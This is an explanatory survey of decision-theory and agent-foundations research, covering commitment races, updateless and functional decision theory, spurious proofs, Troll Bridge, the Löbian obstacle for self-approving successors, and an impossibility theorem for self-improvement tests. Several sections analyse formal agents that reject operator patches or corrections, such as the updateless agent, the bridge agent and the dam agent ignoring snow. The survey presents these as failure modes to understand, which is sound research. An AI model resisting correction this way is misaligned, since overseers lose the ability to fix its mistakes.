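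An agent that simulates its opponent may discover a commitment that the opponent will make only years later, and will then have to adapt to it, so it does not matter which agent commits first in time. This gives each agent a reason to stop thinking about the other and bind itself early. Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making a great many commitments at once. An agent with limited computing power has to decide how much to work out before becoming updateless. It may choose a bad policy if it thinks too little, but if it thinks for longer, it may discover another agent's commitment and have to give way.

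In the number game, an agent that commits to 9 gets $9 if its opponent finds out in time. If both commit to 9 without looking, their demands total 18 and neither gets anything. In Kokotajlo's example, two artificial agents each resolve to punish bullies severely. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. These are two mathematical definitions of a fair division, and they sometimes give different results. When the agents meet years later, their commitments bind them to fight.

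*The Commitment Races problem* argues that even agents clever enough to foresee this could let it happen, because each gains by committing early, although all of them would benefit from learning more first. The human record of avoiding costly fights may not be a good guide, since people can't alter their own code to make a threat irrevocable. Kokotajlo resolved to be updateless when he first learned of the idea, and is now glad he couldn't bind himself to it. He is not certain that commitment races are a big problem.

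*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* adds that sensible choices under uncertainty can still lead to a fight that leaves everyone worse off. Suppose each player in the number game thinks there is a 90% chance that the other will write 1 and a 10% chance that it will write 9. Writing 9 is then worth 0.9 × $9 = $8.10, and writing 5 is worth 0.9 × $5 = $4.50. Both therefore write 9, the better bet given their beliefs, and get nothing because those beliefs were wrong.

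Proposed remedies are at an early stage. In April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) could avoid the race by not simulating its rival until it had committed itself. Within days, the post's author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, and now claims only that the proposal might stop a small overlap between two sides' demands from escalating into disaster.

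*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, aims to make conflicts less harmful by having agents agree to limit the damage from a fight while bargaining as if the damage were unchanged. In the number game, the players might agree to receive $2 each if their numbers clash, but still choose the numbers they would have chosen without the agreement. Both would then do better whenever they clashed and no worse otherwise. They do not have to agree on what is fair, but each has to trust that the other will not demand more because a clash has become less harmful.

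### When the starting beliefs are wrong

An updateless agent can learn. For example, its policy may be to carry an umbrella when it sees clouds. But it uses the beliefs it started with to decide how to respond to evidence and whether to rewrite itself.

In a variant of counterfactual mugging, the predictor uses the same coin every day, and the agent initially thinks the coin is equally likely to have two heads or two tails. Over 1,000 days, a policy of paying $1 on tails to receive $10 on heads has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $4,500. The agent inspects the coin on the first day and finds that it has two tails, but still pays $1 every day from then on, knowing it will never receive the $10.

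If the starting beliefs were reasonable, this is the cost of losing a good bet. But suppose they were mistaken, and a sensible starting probability for a two-headed coin would have been one in a million. Paying is a good policy only if that probability is above 1/11. A person who inspected the coin and learned more about how people make such coins could conclude that she had been wrong to bet on two heads, and stop paying. The updateless agent keeps paying because it still ranks policies by its original probability for a two-headed coin. It also rejects a patch that would make it stop, because by its starting beliefs an agent that accepts the patch after seeing tails gives up $4.50 a day on average. The agent understands what it has observed, but under its theory it can't use the observation to overturn the policy.

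Martín Soto calls starting beliefs of this sort trapped priors. In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), he accepts that updatelessness is exactly right for anyone who only wants to maximise expected value by their starting beliefs. But he thinks updateless agents would probably do worse on average in complex environments, because they would be stuck with bad priors and fail to coordinate with one another. Yudkowsky expects superintelligent agents to be clever enough to avoid such failures. Soto says he has seen no convincing argument that their beliefs, or their ideas of fairness, would converge enough to make this possible.

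Dai has doubts too, and his 2023 post *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* lists commitment races among the unsolved problems.

### Objections to paying the price of a policy

Other critics object to FDT's advice itself. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz describes someone who could avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 and who will never be in a similar position again. FDT tells the victim to refuse because people who refuse rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz calls this insane, since the victim is already being blackmailed and cannot choose not to be.

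FDT does not recommend refusing in every such case. Suppose ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, and blackmailers always target people who would pay but target people who would refuse only by mistake. Refusing is then the better policy only if those mistakes happen less than once in a million cases. Schwarz's victim must therefore be very unlucky, which Schwarz allows for by making the blackmailer extremely reliable. He admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

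William MacAskill makes the same objection in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) with a case in which an agent must take one of two boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will kill the agent painfully, and the right box is safe but costs $100. A long-dead predictor put the bomb there because she predicted that the agent would take the right box. She errs only once in a trillion trillion cases, and the agent can see the bomb. FDT recommends the left box. Its defenders reply that agents disposed to take the left box almost never find a bomb in it, and that before the prediction anyone would prefer a one in 10²⁴ chance of death to a certain loss of $100. That is a good reason to build such an agent, but a weaker reason for an agent that already sees the bomb to take the left box.

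Schwarz also questions whether FDT agents do better. Among people who face the same blackmail demand, those who pay do better than those who refuse. He accepts that one may also count the demands that FDT agents avoid, provided they avoid them because of their own dispositions. But FDT goes further, as his procreation case shows. A man knows that having children would make his life miserable, and he believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather live miserably than not at all, so FDT tells him to have children. A defender can point out that a family that reasoned otherwise would have died out before he was born. Even so, a son who followed CDT would have the same father and a happier life.

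Schwarz would instead keep CDT and change what the agent cares about. A causal agent with enough pride would rather suffer than give in to blackmail, and one that cared about its copy would cooperate with that copy. This is sensible advice for a designer, but a selfish causal agent facing retro-blackmail would refuse to be given more pride, just as it refuses the patch.

### Supposing what is logically impossible

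FDT has no complete account of how an agent should compare its options. The comparison requires supposing that a deterministic procedure gives a different output than it does, which is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Philosophers call such suppositions counterpossibles, and researchers on UDT call them logical counterfactuals. *Functional Decision Theory* names the lack of a satisfactory theory of these suppositions as FDT's main drawback compared with CDT.

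Schwarz thinks the problem is serious. When mathematicians suppose something false, such as that there is a largest prime, they derive a contradiction, from which anything follows in ordinary logic. If FDT used this method, supposing that FDT recommends two boxes would imply both that the opaque box is empty and that it contains a million dollars. An agent must therefore hold some mathematical facts fixed while giving up others, and FDT does not specify which. It is also unclear whether the agent should hold fixed what FDT recommends in other problems. If not, it might choose an act in one problem because of the advantages of a different act in another.

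Yudkowsky and Soares consider this a technical difficulty, not a philosophical one. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although they may be supposing something impossible. People also have some sense of how others' predictions would change if they themselves decided differently. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because nobody yet knows whether the conjecture is true, while an agent may be able to work out what its own procedure will output. Yudkowsky and Soares also reply that CDT has a similar problem in a deterministic world, where a causal agent imagines taking actions that it cannot take.

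Soares and Fallenstein consider drawing a diagram that shows logical connections as well as causal ones. To use it, the agent would have to recognise its own algorithm in the world, even if someone had disguised it or rewritten it in another programming language. It would also have to work out how it affects programs that only roughly resemble it, such as one that copies its choice 80% of the time or one that relies on an imperfect model of it. Nobody knows how to do this in general. In another approach, the agent searches for proofs about what follows from each choice. This avoids the diagram but creates other difficulties.

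Without such an account, it is hard to say exactly what FDT recommends outside simple cases. Cases with copies and perfect predictors are easy, because their behaviour must match the agent's. In bargaining, the result depends on how much the other player's reasoning depends on the agent's, and nobody can yet calculate that.

### Environments that punish a theory

Schwarz observes that someone might punish agents for following FDT and offer causal agents excellent choices. An engineer who expected this should not build an FDT agent. But someone could also punish agents for following any other theory X, by inspecting every agent and destroying those that follow X. An agent with a different theory would survive, however foolish that theory is. Since such punishment can be aimed at every theory, it cannot show that one is worse than another.

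Yudkowsky and Soares agree that no theory does best everywhere. They claim only that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in fair problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in the problem at hand. Newcomb's problem counts as fair because the predictor pays people for taking one box, whatever their reasons. A problem in which someone scans an agent's brain and fines it for following CDT is unfair.

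Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they cannot define fairness precisely. Suppose someone keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who presses the same button as the copy. The FDT agent always presses the same button as its copy and loses, while a causal agent might win. The game seems unfair to the FDT agent, even though the punishment depends only on which button the agent presses. A fairer comparison would have the causal agent play against its own copy, but Yudkowsky and Soares do not know how to find such a counterpart for every problem.

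Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, offers a way to make part of this precise. Sjölander does not cover UDT but compares theories in a similar way, by asking which one a policy-maker should impose on a whole population to maximise average utility. If everyone's beliefs are correct and a theory affects utility only through the acts it recommends, the best choice is what Sjölander calls personal decision theory, under which each agent takes the act that would give it the most utility as an individual. CDT, as Sjölander defines it, instead maximises an average over the population.

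In Newcomb's problem, the proof doesn't apply, because a theory can also affect utility through the predictor, who might detect it from, for example, the agent's eye movements or neural activity. Let Δ be how much more likely the predictor is to expect two-boxing if the policy-maker imposes CDT rather than EDT. If the predictor is accurate enough for EDT to recommend one box, EDT does better than CDT whenever Δ is greater than the small prize divided by the large one, which is 0.001 for prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000. A theory also affects utility by a route other than the agent's act when someone punishes the theory directly. To simplify the comparison, Sjölander assumes that if two theories recommend the same act to everyone, the predictor treats their followers alike. This assumption comes close to the definition of fairness that Yudkowsky and Soares were looking for, but it doesn't settle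 the game with the copied agent.

An engineer still has to consider how likely each kind of environment is. The human in the number game, like the blackmailer, doesn't need to care which theory the agent follows. She would write 9 against any agent she expected to predict her number and adjust its own to fit.

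## Why an agent that reasons by proof will not cross the Troll Bridge

An agent that always avoids an action never finds out what the action would have led to, so a false belief about it can last indefinitely. For example, the agent in the cosmic-ray problem takes $1 instead of $100 because it believes it would take the $100 only if a cosmic ray had damaged it. This belief is true, and when damage does make it take the $100, the $1,000 check-up leaves it $900 worse off. The agent wrongly concludes that it would also lose $900 if it took the $100 after ordinary deliberation, and it never discovers the mistake because it never takes the $100 that way.

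The opposite belief would also confirm itself. An evidential agent that expects to take the $100 treats taking the $1 as a sign of damage, values it at $1 − $1,000 = −$999, and takes the $100. An agent that starts with the wrong expectation may still take the $1, even if it is somewhat uncertain about its own choice. If cosmic rays are the cause in a fraction s of the cases where it takes the $100, doing so is worth $100 − s × $1,000, which exceeds $1 only when s is below 9.9%. Soares and Fallenstein blame conditioning, which brings in facts about what might actually cause the agent to take an action, even though those facts have no bearing on what would happen if it chose that action.

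Agents that learn can get stuck in the same way. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by simulating a market in which traders bet on them. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes a trader who spends all its wealth on bets about what will happen if the agent takes each action. The trader bets accurately on the action the agent will take and bets that the other action would turn out badly. The agent then avoids the other action, so the bets on it lapse. The trader loses nothing and can do the same in the next round.

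### Löb's theorem

False beliefs about untaken actions can even come from valid proofs. An agent that searches for proofs about what follows from each action is affected by a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. The theorem applies to formal systems that can reason about their own proofs, such as Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers.

Write □P for "PA proves P". One might expect PA to prove □P → P ("if PA proves P, then P is true") for every statement P. In fact it does so only for statements that it can prove anyway. As Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, explain the theorem, if one can prove that a proof of P would imply the truth of P, then one can prove P. In symbols:

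□(□P → P) → □P

This follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. As *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* explains, no consistent theory with enough arithmetic and a suitable set of axioms can prove its own consistency. If PA proves □P → P, then PA with the added axiom "P is false" proves that PA does not prove P. This enlarged system is inconsistent only if PA proves P, so it has in effect proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem it must be inconsistent, which means that PA proves P.

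Acting on proofs about yourself has strange consequences. *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* describes someone who resolves to kill himself if he can prove that he will, and otherwise to drink coffee. A proof that he will kill himself would lead him to do it, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. The post points out that proving you will do something is not a good reason to do it.

### The five-and-ten problem

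An agent that cares only about money can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. Demski and Garrabrant represent the agent and its world as two short programs that can refer to each other's code. The world pays out whatever the agent takes. The agent spends a long time looking for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y", where x and y are each 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

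Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0".

1. Suppose PA proves P.
2. If the agent searches for long enough, it finds the proof. Since 5 is greater than 0, it takes the $5.
3. It gets $5, so the first half of P is true.
4. It does not take the $10, so the second half is true as well. In standard logic, an "if" statement with a false condition is true whatever comes after the condition.
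5. So if PA proves P, then P is true.
6. Steps 1 to 5 use only the code of the two programs, so PA can carry them out. PA therefore proves □P → P.
7. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.
8. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Nothing in it is false, but the agent wrongly treats "if I take the $10, I get $0" as a reason to leave the $10, when the statement is true only because the agent leaves it. Searching longer makes this error more likely, because the agent is more likely to find the proof.

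The example is slightly contrived, because the agent needs a proof to take the $5 but takes the $10 by default. An agent that looked for the shortest proofs first, and acted on the first one it found, would take the $10, because a genuine proof of what each bill is worth is very short. But *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* shows that this protection can fail if the world runs a long calculation before paying the larger sum. The genuine proof then has to follow the whole calculation, while the spurious proof can skip it and stays about as short as before.

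People don't seem to have this trouble. Someone who knows she will take the $10 might say that she would have to be blind to take the $5. This is absurd but harmless, because she still takes the $10. The formal agent believes something equally absurd about the $10 and acts on it.

### Acting against any proof about oneself

The standard remedy is the chicken rule: if the agent ever proves that it will not take an action, it takes that action immediately.

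Suppose an agent with this rule proved that taking the $10 would get it $0. It can also prove from the world's code that taking the $10 would get it $10. Both statements can be true only if it does not take the $10, so it has proved that it will not take it. The rule then makes it take the $10, which gets it $10. A proof of the spurious statement would now make that statement false, so step 5 fails and Löb's theorem no longer applies.

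If PA is consistent, the agent never has to use the rule. If the agent proved in PA that it would not take an action, the rule would make it take that action. PA could then also prove that the agent took it, because PA can verify the result of any computation that finishes, and this would be a contradiction. A consistent PA therefore never proves that the agent will avoid an action, so the agent can compare its options without having already ruled one out.

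### The bridge

In *Troll Bridge*, Abram Demski describes a problem, based on results by Sam Eisenstat, that survives this remedy. An agent wants to cross a river. It can wade through the stream or use a bridge, but a troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses it "for a dumb reason", such as unsound logic. In the first version, this means that the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent:

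| | PA is consistent | PA is inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Cross the bridge | +10 | −10 |
| Wade | 0 | 0 |

Mathematicians almost universally believe that PA is consistent, so crossing the bridge looks worthwhile. The agent looks for proofs of statements of the form "if I do this, I get that" and takes the action with the highest utility it can prove. If it proves nothing, it wades. This design has a built-in chicken rule, meaning that the agent would cross if it proved that it would not. Such a proof would also let it prove that crossing yields +10, the highest utility available, because an "if" statement with a false condition is true.

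Let C be the statement "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

1. Suppose PA proves C.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
3. The agent can prove that wading yields 0, so it crosses only if it has proved that crossing yields 0 or +10.
4. Crossing cannot yield −10 and one of these as well, so PA proves that the agent does not cross.
5. That proof triggers the built-in chicken rule, so PA can also prove that the agent does cross. PA is therefore inconsistent.
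6. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
7. So if PA proves C, then C is true. PA can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves □C → C.
8. By Löb's theorem, PA proves C.
9. The agent finds this proof and a proof that wading yields 0. Unless PA is inconsistent, it finds no proof that crossing yields anything better, so it wades.

Demski's own version applies Löb's theorem while still assuming that the agent crosses. A commenter pointed out that this is not valid in general. Proving □C → C first, without that assumption, avoids the problem.

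Another commenter thought the agent's reasoning was perfectly sane. An agent that crosses must have proved that the bridge is safe. That means it has proved its own logic consistent, which only an inconsistent logic can do. Demski agrees that wading is understandable, because an agent that needs proof can't prove the bridge safe. He objects to the agent's certainty that the bridge would blow up, when it ought to be unsure. The agent also reasons as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

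### When the agent can weigh the risk

An agent that uses probabilities doesn't need proof that the bridge is safe, so it should be able to cross if it decides the odds are good. Demski tests this with an agent that gives probability 1 to anything PA proves and 0 to anything PA refutes. If the agent gives crossing probability 0, it crosses, which is its version of the chicken rule. If it gives not crossing probability 0, it does not cross. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected utility and wades if they tie. The troll now blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule.

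1. Suppose PA proves C. The agent then expects −10 from crossing and 0 from wading.
2. Suppose it crosses anyway. It can't have done so for the expected utility, so it must have crossed because of the chicken rule.
3. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
4. So a proof of C would make C true. PA can verify this, and by Löb's theorem it proves C.

The agent is now certain that crossing would cause the explosion, so it wades. The size of the harm makes no difference. If the explosion caused a loss of only 0.000001, an agent that weighed the risk in the ordinary way would cross unless it thought an explosion more than 99.99999% likely. The proof-based agent gives up the +10 to avoid that loss. It doesn't matter how unlikely it thought an explosion was before it found the proof, because the proof made it certain.

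Demski calls the Troll Bridge "the real smoking lesion". In both problems, a hidden fault makes the agent more likely to take an action and also causes a disaster. The agent avoids the action even though avoiding it does not cure the fault. Yudkowsky and Soares dismissed the original smoking lesion partly because it requires an agent that does not know its own desires. The agent at the bridge, however, can know its entire source code and lacks only a proof that its logic is consistent, which no consistent agent of this kind can have.

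Demski uses a chess example to explain his objection to the reasoning. A player sees that she can force checkmate in four moves by endangering her queen. She reasons that only poor players endanger their queens and that a poor player would bungle the checkmate, so she chooses another move. In discussion, Demski conceded that a player with an independent reason to doubt her skill might sensibly avoid such a move. But it makes no sense for her to reject the move only because she would play badly afterwards, when she expects to play badly only because she made the move. He thinks the probabilistic agent's case against crossing is circular in the same way.

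The proof-based agent would also reject a correction. Suppose someone offers it a patch that would make it cross, and it will wade if it declines. Accepting has the same possible outcomes as crossing, so the agent can repeat the proof with "accept the patch" in place of "cross", and it declines. Its own reasoning therefore keeps it from fixing the failure. Experience won't make it reconsider either, because each time it wades, it believes it has avoided an explosion.

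### Random exploration

Since the agent's mistake concerns an action it never takes, one could force it to try every action occasionally at random, which Demski and Garrabrant call epsilon-exploration. The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore, or it could treat those occasions as special cases and learn nothing from them about its ordinary choices. In the five-and-ten problem, exploration would let the agent see that taking the $10 bill gets it $10.

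The troll, however, counts exploring at random as a dumb reason to cross and blows up the bridge. If the agent has a proof that crossing yields −10, it can cross only by exploring or because of the chicken rule, and the troll punishes both. A proof of C would therefore make C true, as before. Demski sees exploration as a close relative of the chicken rule, which makes an agent take an action when it is certain that it won't. A looser version of the rule would do the same whenever the action's probability fell below a small threshold. Exploration has nearly the same effect, but the randomness comes from outside.

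He adds that an exploring logical inductor might cross successfully for a long time, collecting +10 each time, and then find the proof and stop crossing. He leaves out the derivation for this case, so it is less well supported than the others.

Exploration can also teach an agent the wrong lesson when others can predict the agent's behavior. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read its source code and wants someone who would never steal. A rare random theft might go unpredicted or unpunished, so exploration would make stealing look profitable. But if the agent had a policy of stealing, the interviewer would see that in the code and not hire the agent.

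### Expectations that do not follow from proofs

A commenter on *Troll Bridge* suggested letting the agent stop thinking before it reaches the harmful proof. In the agent's place, he would tell himself that he is generally reasonable, cross the bridge and think no more about it. Demski replied that the proof is short, so the agent would have to stop very early, when its other estimates were still unreliable. The agent would also need a way to know which thoughts to avoid without first thinking them through.

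Other proposals change how the agent works out what an action would lead to. *A possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* argues that an agent should not infer the value of an option from the fact that it chose the option. Similarly, one commenter on the Troll Bridge problem thought that the agent's conclusion was correct only for an observer. Someone who knows the code and sees the agent start to cross should infer that its logic is inconsistent and expect an explosion, but the agent itself should consider only what its crossing would cause. This approach is close to causal decision theory.

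Demski prefers to have the agent learn its expectations from experience. These expectations would have to match the results of the actions the agent takes, but need not agree with everything that logically follows from an action. An agent that had safely crossed many similar bridges could then expect +10 from this one, even if crossing logically implied −10. The commenter who had suggested stopping early worried about building an agent that ignores conclusive evidence. Demski answered that any solution has to accept something like this, because an agent whose expectations always follow logical implication will refuse to cross.

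This seems right for the agents he describes, but his remedy works only if the agent can learn from experience. An agent that expects an explosion from the start will stay off the bridge and learn nothing, and if it explores at random, the troll will blow up the bridge and confirm its expectation. Demski notes a similar limit for agents that learn from rewards without reasoning about proofs. Such an agent may never learn to cross if the troll punishes exploration, but if its initial estimate of the value of crossing is high enough, it will cross from the beginning and keep crossing. The agent that reasons by proof refuses to cross regardless of its initial beliefs.

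### Whether the failure is an artefact

*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* argues that the reasoning confuses two meanings of "the agent proves P". The phrase could mean that a proof exists in the agent's formal system or that the agent's search finds one, and real agents, which have limited time, may never find some proofs that exist. A commenter raised the same difficulty for the Troll Bridge. If "provable" means provable in PA, an agent with limited time might cross before finding the proof. If it means provable by the agent's own search, the ordinary version of Löb's theorem does not apply, because such a search can prove only finitely many things.

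Demski's answer relies on *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016), which proves a version of Löb's theorem for systems with limited memory and processing speed. Demski concedes that applying it to the bridge takes further assumptions, since a limited search might not find the right proof. So limited computing power might protect a particular agent, but it isn't a general defence.

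Another objection is that the result depends on an arbitrary detail of the agent's code. If the agent crosses by default when it has proved nothing, the original proof fails. Demski restores the result by having the troll also blow up the bridge when the agent crosses by default. Changing the troll to suit the agent may look unfair, like punishing people for following a particular decision theory. The version is easier to defend as fair if the troll responds only to whether PA is consistent, because the payoffs then depend on what the agent does and on a fact of arithmetic. But wading is also easier to defend in that version. In the probabilistic version, wading is clearly a mistake, but the troll reacts to the agent's reason for crossing.

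Demski doesn't claim that such situations are common. The most relevant danger he can think of is an alien superintelligence that sets traps for AI systems built by humans, and this isn't high on his list of concerns. He and Garrabrant study these problems mainly to test theories of what it means for an agent to consider an action it won't take. If an agent fails to choose the larger of two bills, the theory behind it is missing something, even if no engineer would build that agent.

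Using probabilities does remove a related difficulty. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) discusses agents that must prove that their actions meet some standard before taking them. Löb's theorem makes it hard for such agents to preserve their own properties over time, but Stuart Armstrong noted in 2013 that this obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically, which can act on high confidence instead of proof. The probabilistic agent at the Troll Bridge does not require proof either, but it finds a proof that crossing would be a disaster and has complete confidence in it.

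## Why a proof-based agent cannot approve a successor as strong as itself

The agent at the Troll Bridge turns down a patch because it can prove that accepting would end badly. An agent can also turn down a good patch merely because it finds no proof that accepting would end well.

Requiring a proof before any rewrite seems sensible, since the rewritten agent may not want to undo a mistake. The best-known design of this kind is Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine of 2003, which rewrites its code only after proving that the change would raise its expected utility. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that approve successors much like themselves, which approve further successors in turn. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call these tiling agents because the same pattern repeats from one generation to the next. The most straightforward way to build one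 fails because of Löb's theorem, a difficulty known as the Löbian obstacle.

### What the agent has to prove

Suppose an agent operates a dam to keep the valley below from flooding. It takes an action only if it can prove, in a formal system T, that the action keeps the valley dry. T consists of Peano arithmetic and a description of the dam. The agent is considering handing the dam over to a successor that follows the same rule with the same system but thinks much faster.

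1. To hand over control, the agent must prove that doing so keeps the valley dry.
2. It can't work out in advance everything the successor will do. The successor will find proofs that the agent has not found, which is the point of building it.
3. The agent therefore needs a general argument that whatever the successor does will keep the valley dry.
4. It can prove from the successor's code that the successor takes an action only if T proves that the action keeps the valley dry.
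5. To complete the argument, it needs to know, for every action, that if T proves the action safe, then the action is safe.
6. The agent's own proofs are in T, so T itself would have to prove this. By Löb's theorem, T can do so only for actions that it can already prove safe.

If T proved step 5 for every action, it would therefore prove that every action is safe, including opening all the gates in a storm, so an agent that relied on T could justify any action.

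The agent cannot solve the problem by handling dangerous actions separately. It can prove that opening all the gates would flood the valley, but it cannot prove that the successor will never find a proof that this is safe. That would require proving that T is consistent, because an inconsistent system proves everything, and Gödel's theorem prevents a consistent T from proving its own consistency.

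The agent cannot accept in advance the conclusions of proofs it has not seen. If the successor showed it any particular proof, the agent could check each line and accept the conclusion.

### How trust runs down

The agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker system. Call the original system T₁. Let T₂ be T₁ with extra axioms stating that whatever T₁ proves is true, and let T₃ add the same axioms about T₂. The extra axioms in T₂ let an agent that uses it complete step 5 for a successor that uses T₁, but the agent cannot complete the step for a successor that also uses T₂.

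An agent that starts with T₁₀ can therefore build one that uses T₉, which can build one that uses T₈. After nine rewrites the agent uses T₁, and it can't approve any successor that uses T₁ or anything stronger. Starting with T₁₀₀ only postpones this. Each rewrite may make the agent faster, but it can then prove less, including about its own successors, whereas a self-improving agent would need to be able to prove more.

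Yudkowsky and Herreshoff show that more elaborate constructions can avoid the obstacle, but they think these only partly resolve the underlying puzzle. An agent can also trust its successors too readily, as in Yudkowsky's procrastination paradox. In the paradox, an agent wants someone to press a button at some point, and it doesn't matter when. Each day, it reasons that tomorrow's version of itself has the same goal and will make sure the button gets pressed, so it can leave the button alone today. Every later version reasons the same way, so no one ever presses the button.

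### Why a correct patch can fail the test

Any repair to an agent's decision procedure turns the agent into a successor, so the obstacle applies to repairs too. Suppose the dam's operators notice that the agent ignores melting snow when forecasting floods. They write a patch that corrects the forecast and leaves everything else alone, including the system T. The patch is sound, and the agent may agree that snow matters. But to accept the patch, the agent must prove that its patched self, which will still act on proofs in T, will keep the valley dry. That proof fails at step 5. If the agent keeps its current code whenever it can't prove that a change is safe, it will go on ignoring the snow.

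The agent cannot verify the remedy using its own theory. Someone who uses a stronger system, or a human engineer who trusts ordinary arithmetic, could approve the remedy without contradicting anything the agent has proved.

Because of the Löbian obstacle, an agent that insists on a safety proof must reject ordinary safe programs as well as strange ones that nobody needs. It can't even approve an exact copy of itself.

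The agent can still approve some repairs. If a patch replaces a table of a thousand gate settings, the agent can check all thousand. It can also let a faster program suggest actions, then check the proof of each one itself before acting. This arrangement is safe by the agent's own standard, but the original agent must stay in charge permanently, any flaw in its checking remains, and it can act only as fast as it can check proofs.

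### Trust that falls short of proof

Armstrong observed that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but he did not show that they would approve successors like themselves. Demski and colleagues sketch results of this kind for agents that maximise expected utility, including several versions of updateless decision theory.

An agent that reasons with probabilities still has some difficulties with self-reference. Let X be the sentence "I assign this sentence less than 50% probability". An agent that knows it assigns X 49% can see that X is true and should be certain of it, while an agent that knows it assigns X 51% can see that X is false and should give it no credence. In 2013, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found a solution called probabilistic reflection. The agent assigns X exactly 50% but knows its own probabilities only to within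 a margin. It can make the margin as small as it likes but never zero, so it can never tell whether its probability for X is 50% or slightly less. They proved only that suitable probabilities exist, and no program could calculate them in full.

A program can calculate a logical inductor's probabilities, though very slowly. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proved in 2016 that a logical inductor learns to trust its later beliefs without knowing what it will discover in the meantime. Roughly, if it supposes that it will assign a statement at least 90% next year, then under that supposition it assigns the statement at least about 90% now.

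That guarantee holds only in the long run, with no date by which the trust becomes reliable. It also covers only beliefs, and an agent that approves a successor has to trust its actions. The dam agent might fully trust its successor's forecast of the water level but still doubt the successor's decision to open a gate or leave it shut, because that decision depends on what the successor thinks would happen under the option it rejects. *Tiling Agents*, a LessWrong index of posts on the subject, lists a June 2018 post titled "Logical Inductor Tiling and Why it's Hard".

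A third approach changes the rules for reasoning about one's own beliefs. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, points out that Löb's theorem isn't only about arithmetic. It holds for the beliefs of any agent that meets four conditions:

- The agent can form sentences that refer to themselves, such as "if I believe this sentence, then it will rain".
- If it believes both a conditional and the condition, it believes what follows.
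- If it believes something, it believes that it believes it.
- It believes everything that its logic proves.

The most common logic of belief in philosophy and computer science satisfies the last three conditions and adds that a rational agent never believes a contradiction. If the agent can form self-referential sentences, this addition implies that it does believe one. Let F be a contradiction. The logic proves that the agent does not believe F, so it also proves "if the agent believes F, then F is true", because the "if" part is false. By the fourth condition, the agent believes this conditional. By Löb's theorem, it therefore believes F. The standard logic of knowledge has a worse problem, because it assumes that whatever an agent knows is true, and with self-reference added it implies that the agent knows every statement.

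Ahrenbach proposes two logics that avoid the obstacle. He thinks that a model of a human-like reasoner has to allow self-reference, and all the usual logics of this family share the second and fourth conditions, so the third is the natural one to give up. Without it, an agent can believe something and not believe that it does.

This may describe people well, but it doesn't help the agent at the dam. For that agent, believing something means having a proof of it in T, and provability in T satisfies all four conditions as a matter of mathematics. The agent could use a Löb-safe logic only if it stopped treating proof in T as its standard of belief, and it would have to approve that change, like any other, by a proof in T.

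### Whether any automatic test would do

An agent could also test proposed successors without relying on proof. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, October 2026) considers any program that receives the agent's current code and a proposed replacement, and must accept or reject the replacement. The paper proves that no such test is both sound, meaning it accepts only genuine improvements, and complete, meaning it accepts all of them.

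In their simplest version, a program scores 1 if it prints 1 and stops when given the input 0, and otherwise it scores 0. The current agent scores 0. The proposed replacement contains the code of the test and, by a standard theorem of Stephen Kleene's, can also refer to its own code. It runs the test on itself and then does the opposite of what the verdict calls for:

- If the test accepts it, it prints 0. It is no improvement, so the test is not sound.
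- If the test rejects it, it prints 1. It is an improvement, so the test is not complete.

The proof assumes that the test is a program that always finishes with an answer and can handle every possible pair of programs. It also assumes that the true score depends only on a program's behaviour, not on its code, and that at least two possible behaviours have different scores. Replacements can run for any length of time, and their behaviour can depend on the test's verdict. The score need not be computable.

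Moser and colleagues also rule out some likely workarounds. One is to require less of the program, so that it only has to find one improvement in any list of proposals that contains one. This fails because whoever writes the list can include a replacement that responds to the search. A randomized test that errs at most a third of the time also fails, since an ordinary program could work through every possible sequence of coin tosses and give the likelier answer. Keeping the test secret makes it harder to write the replacement that defeats it, but that replacement still exists. The theorem does not cover a test that consults a human, because a human is not a program that always finishes with an answer.

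The mathematics is old, as the paper acknowledges. For a test applied to one replacement at a time, the result is close to Rice's theorem of 1953, that no program can decide any non-trivial question about what programs in general will do.

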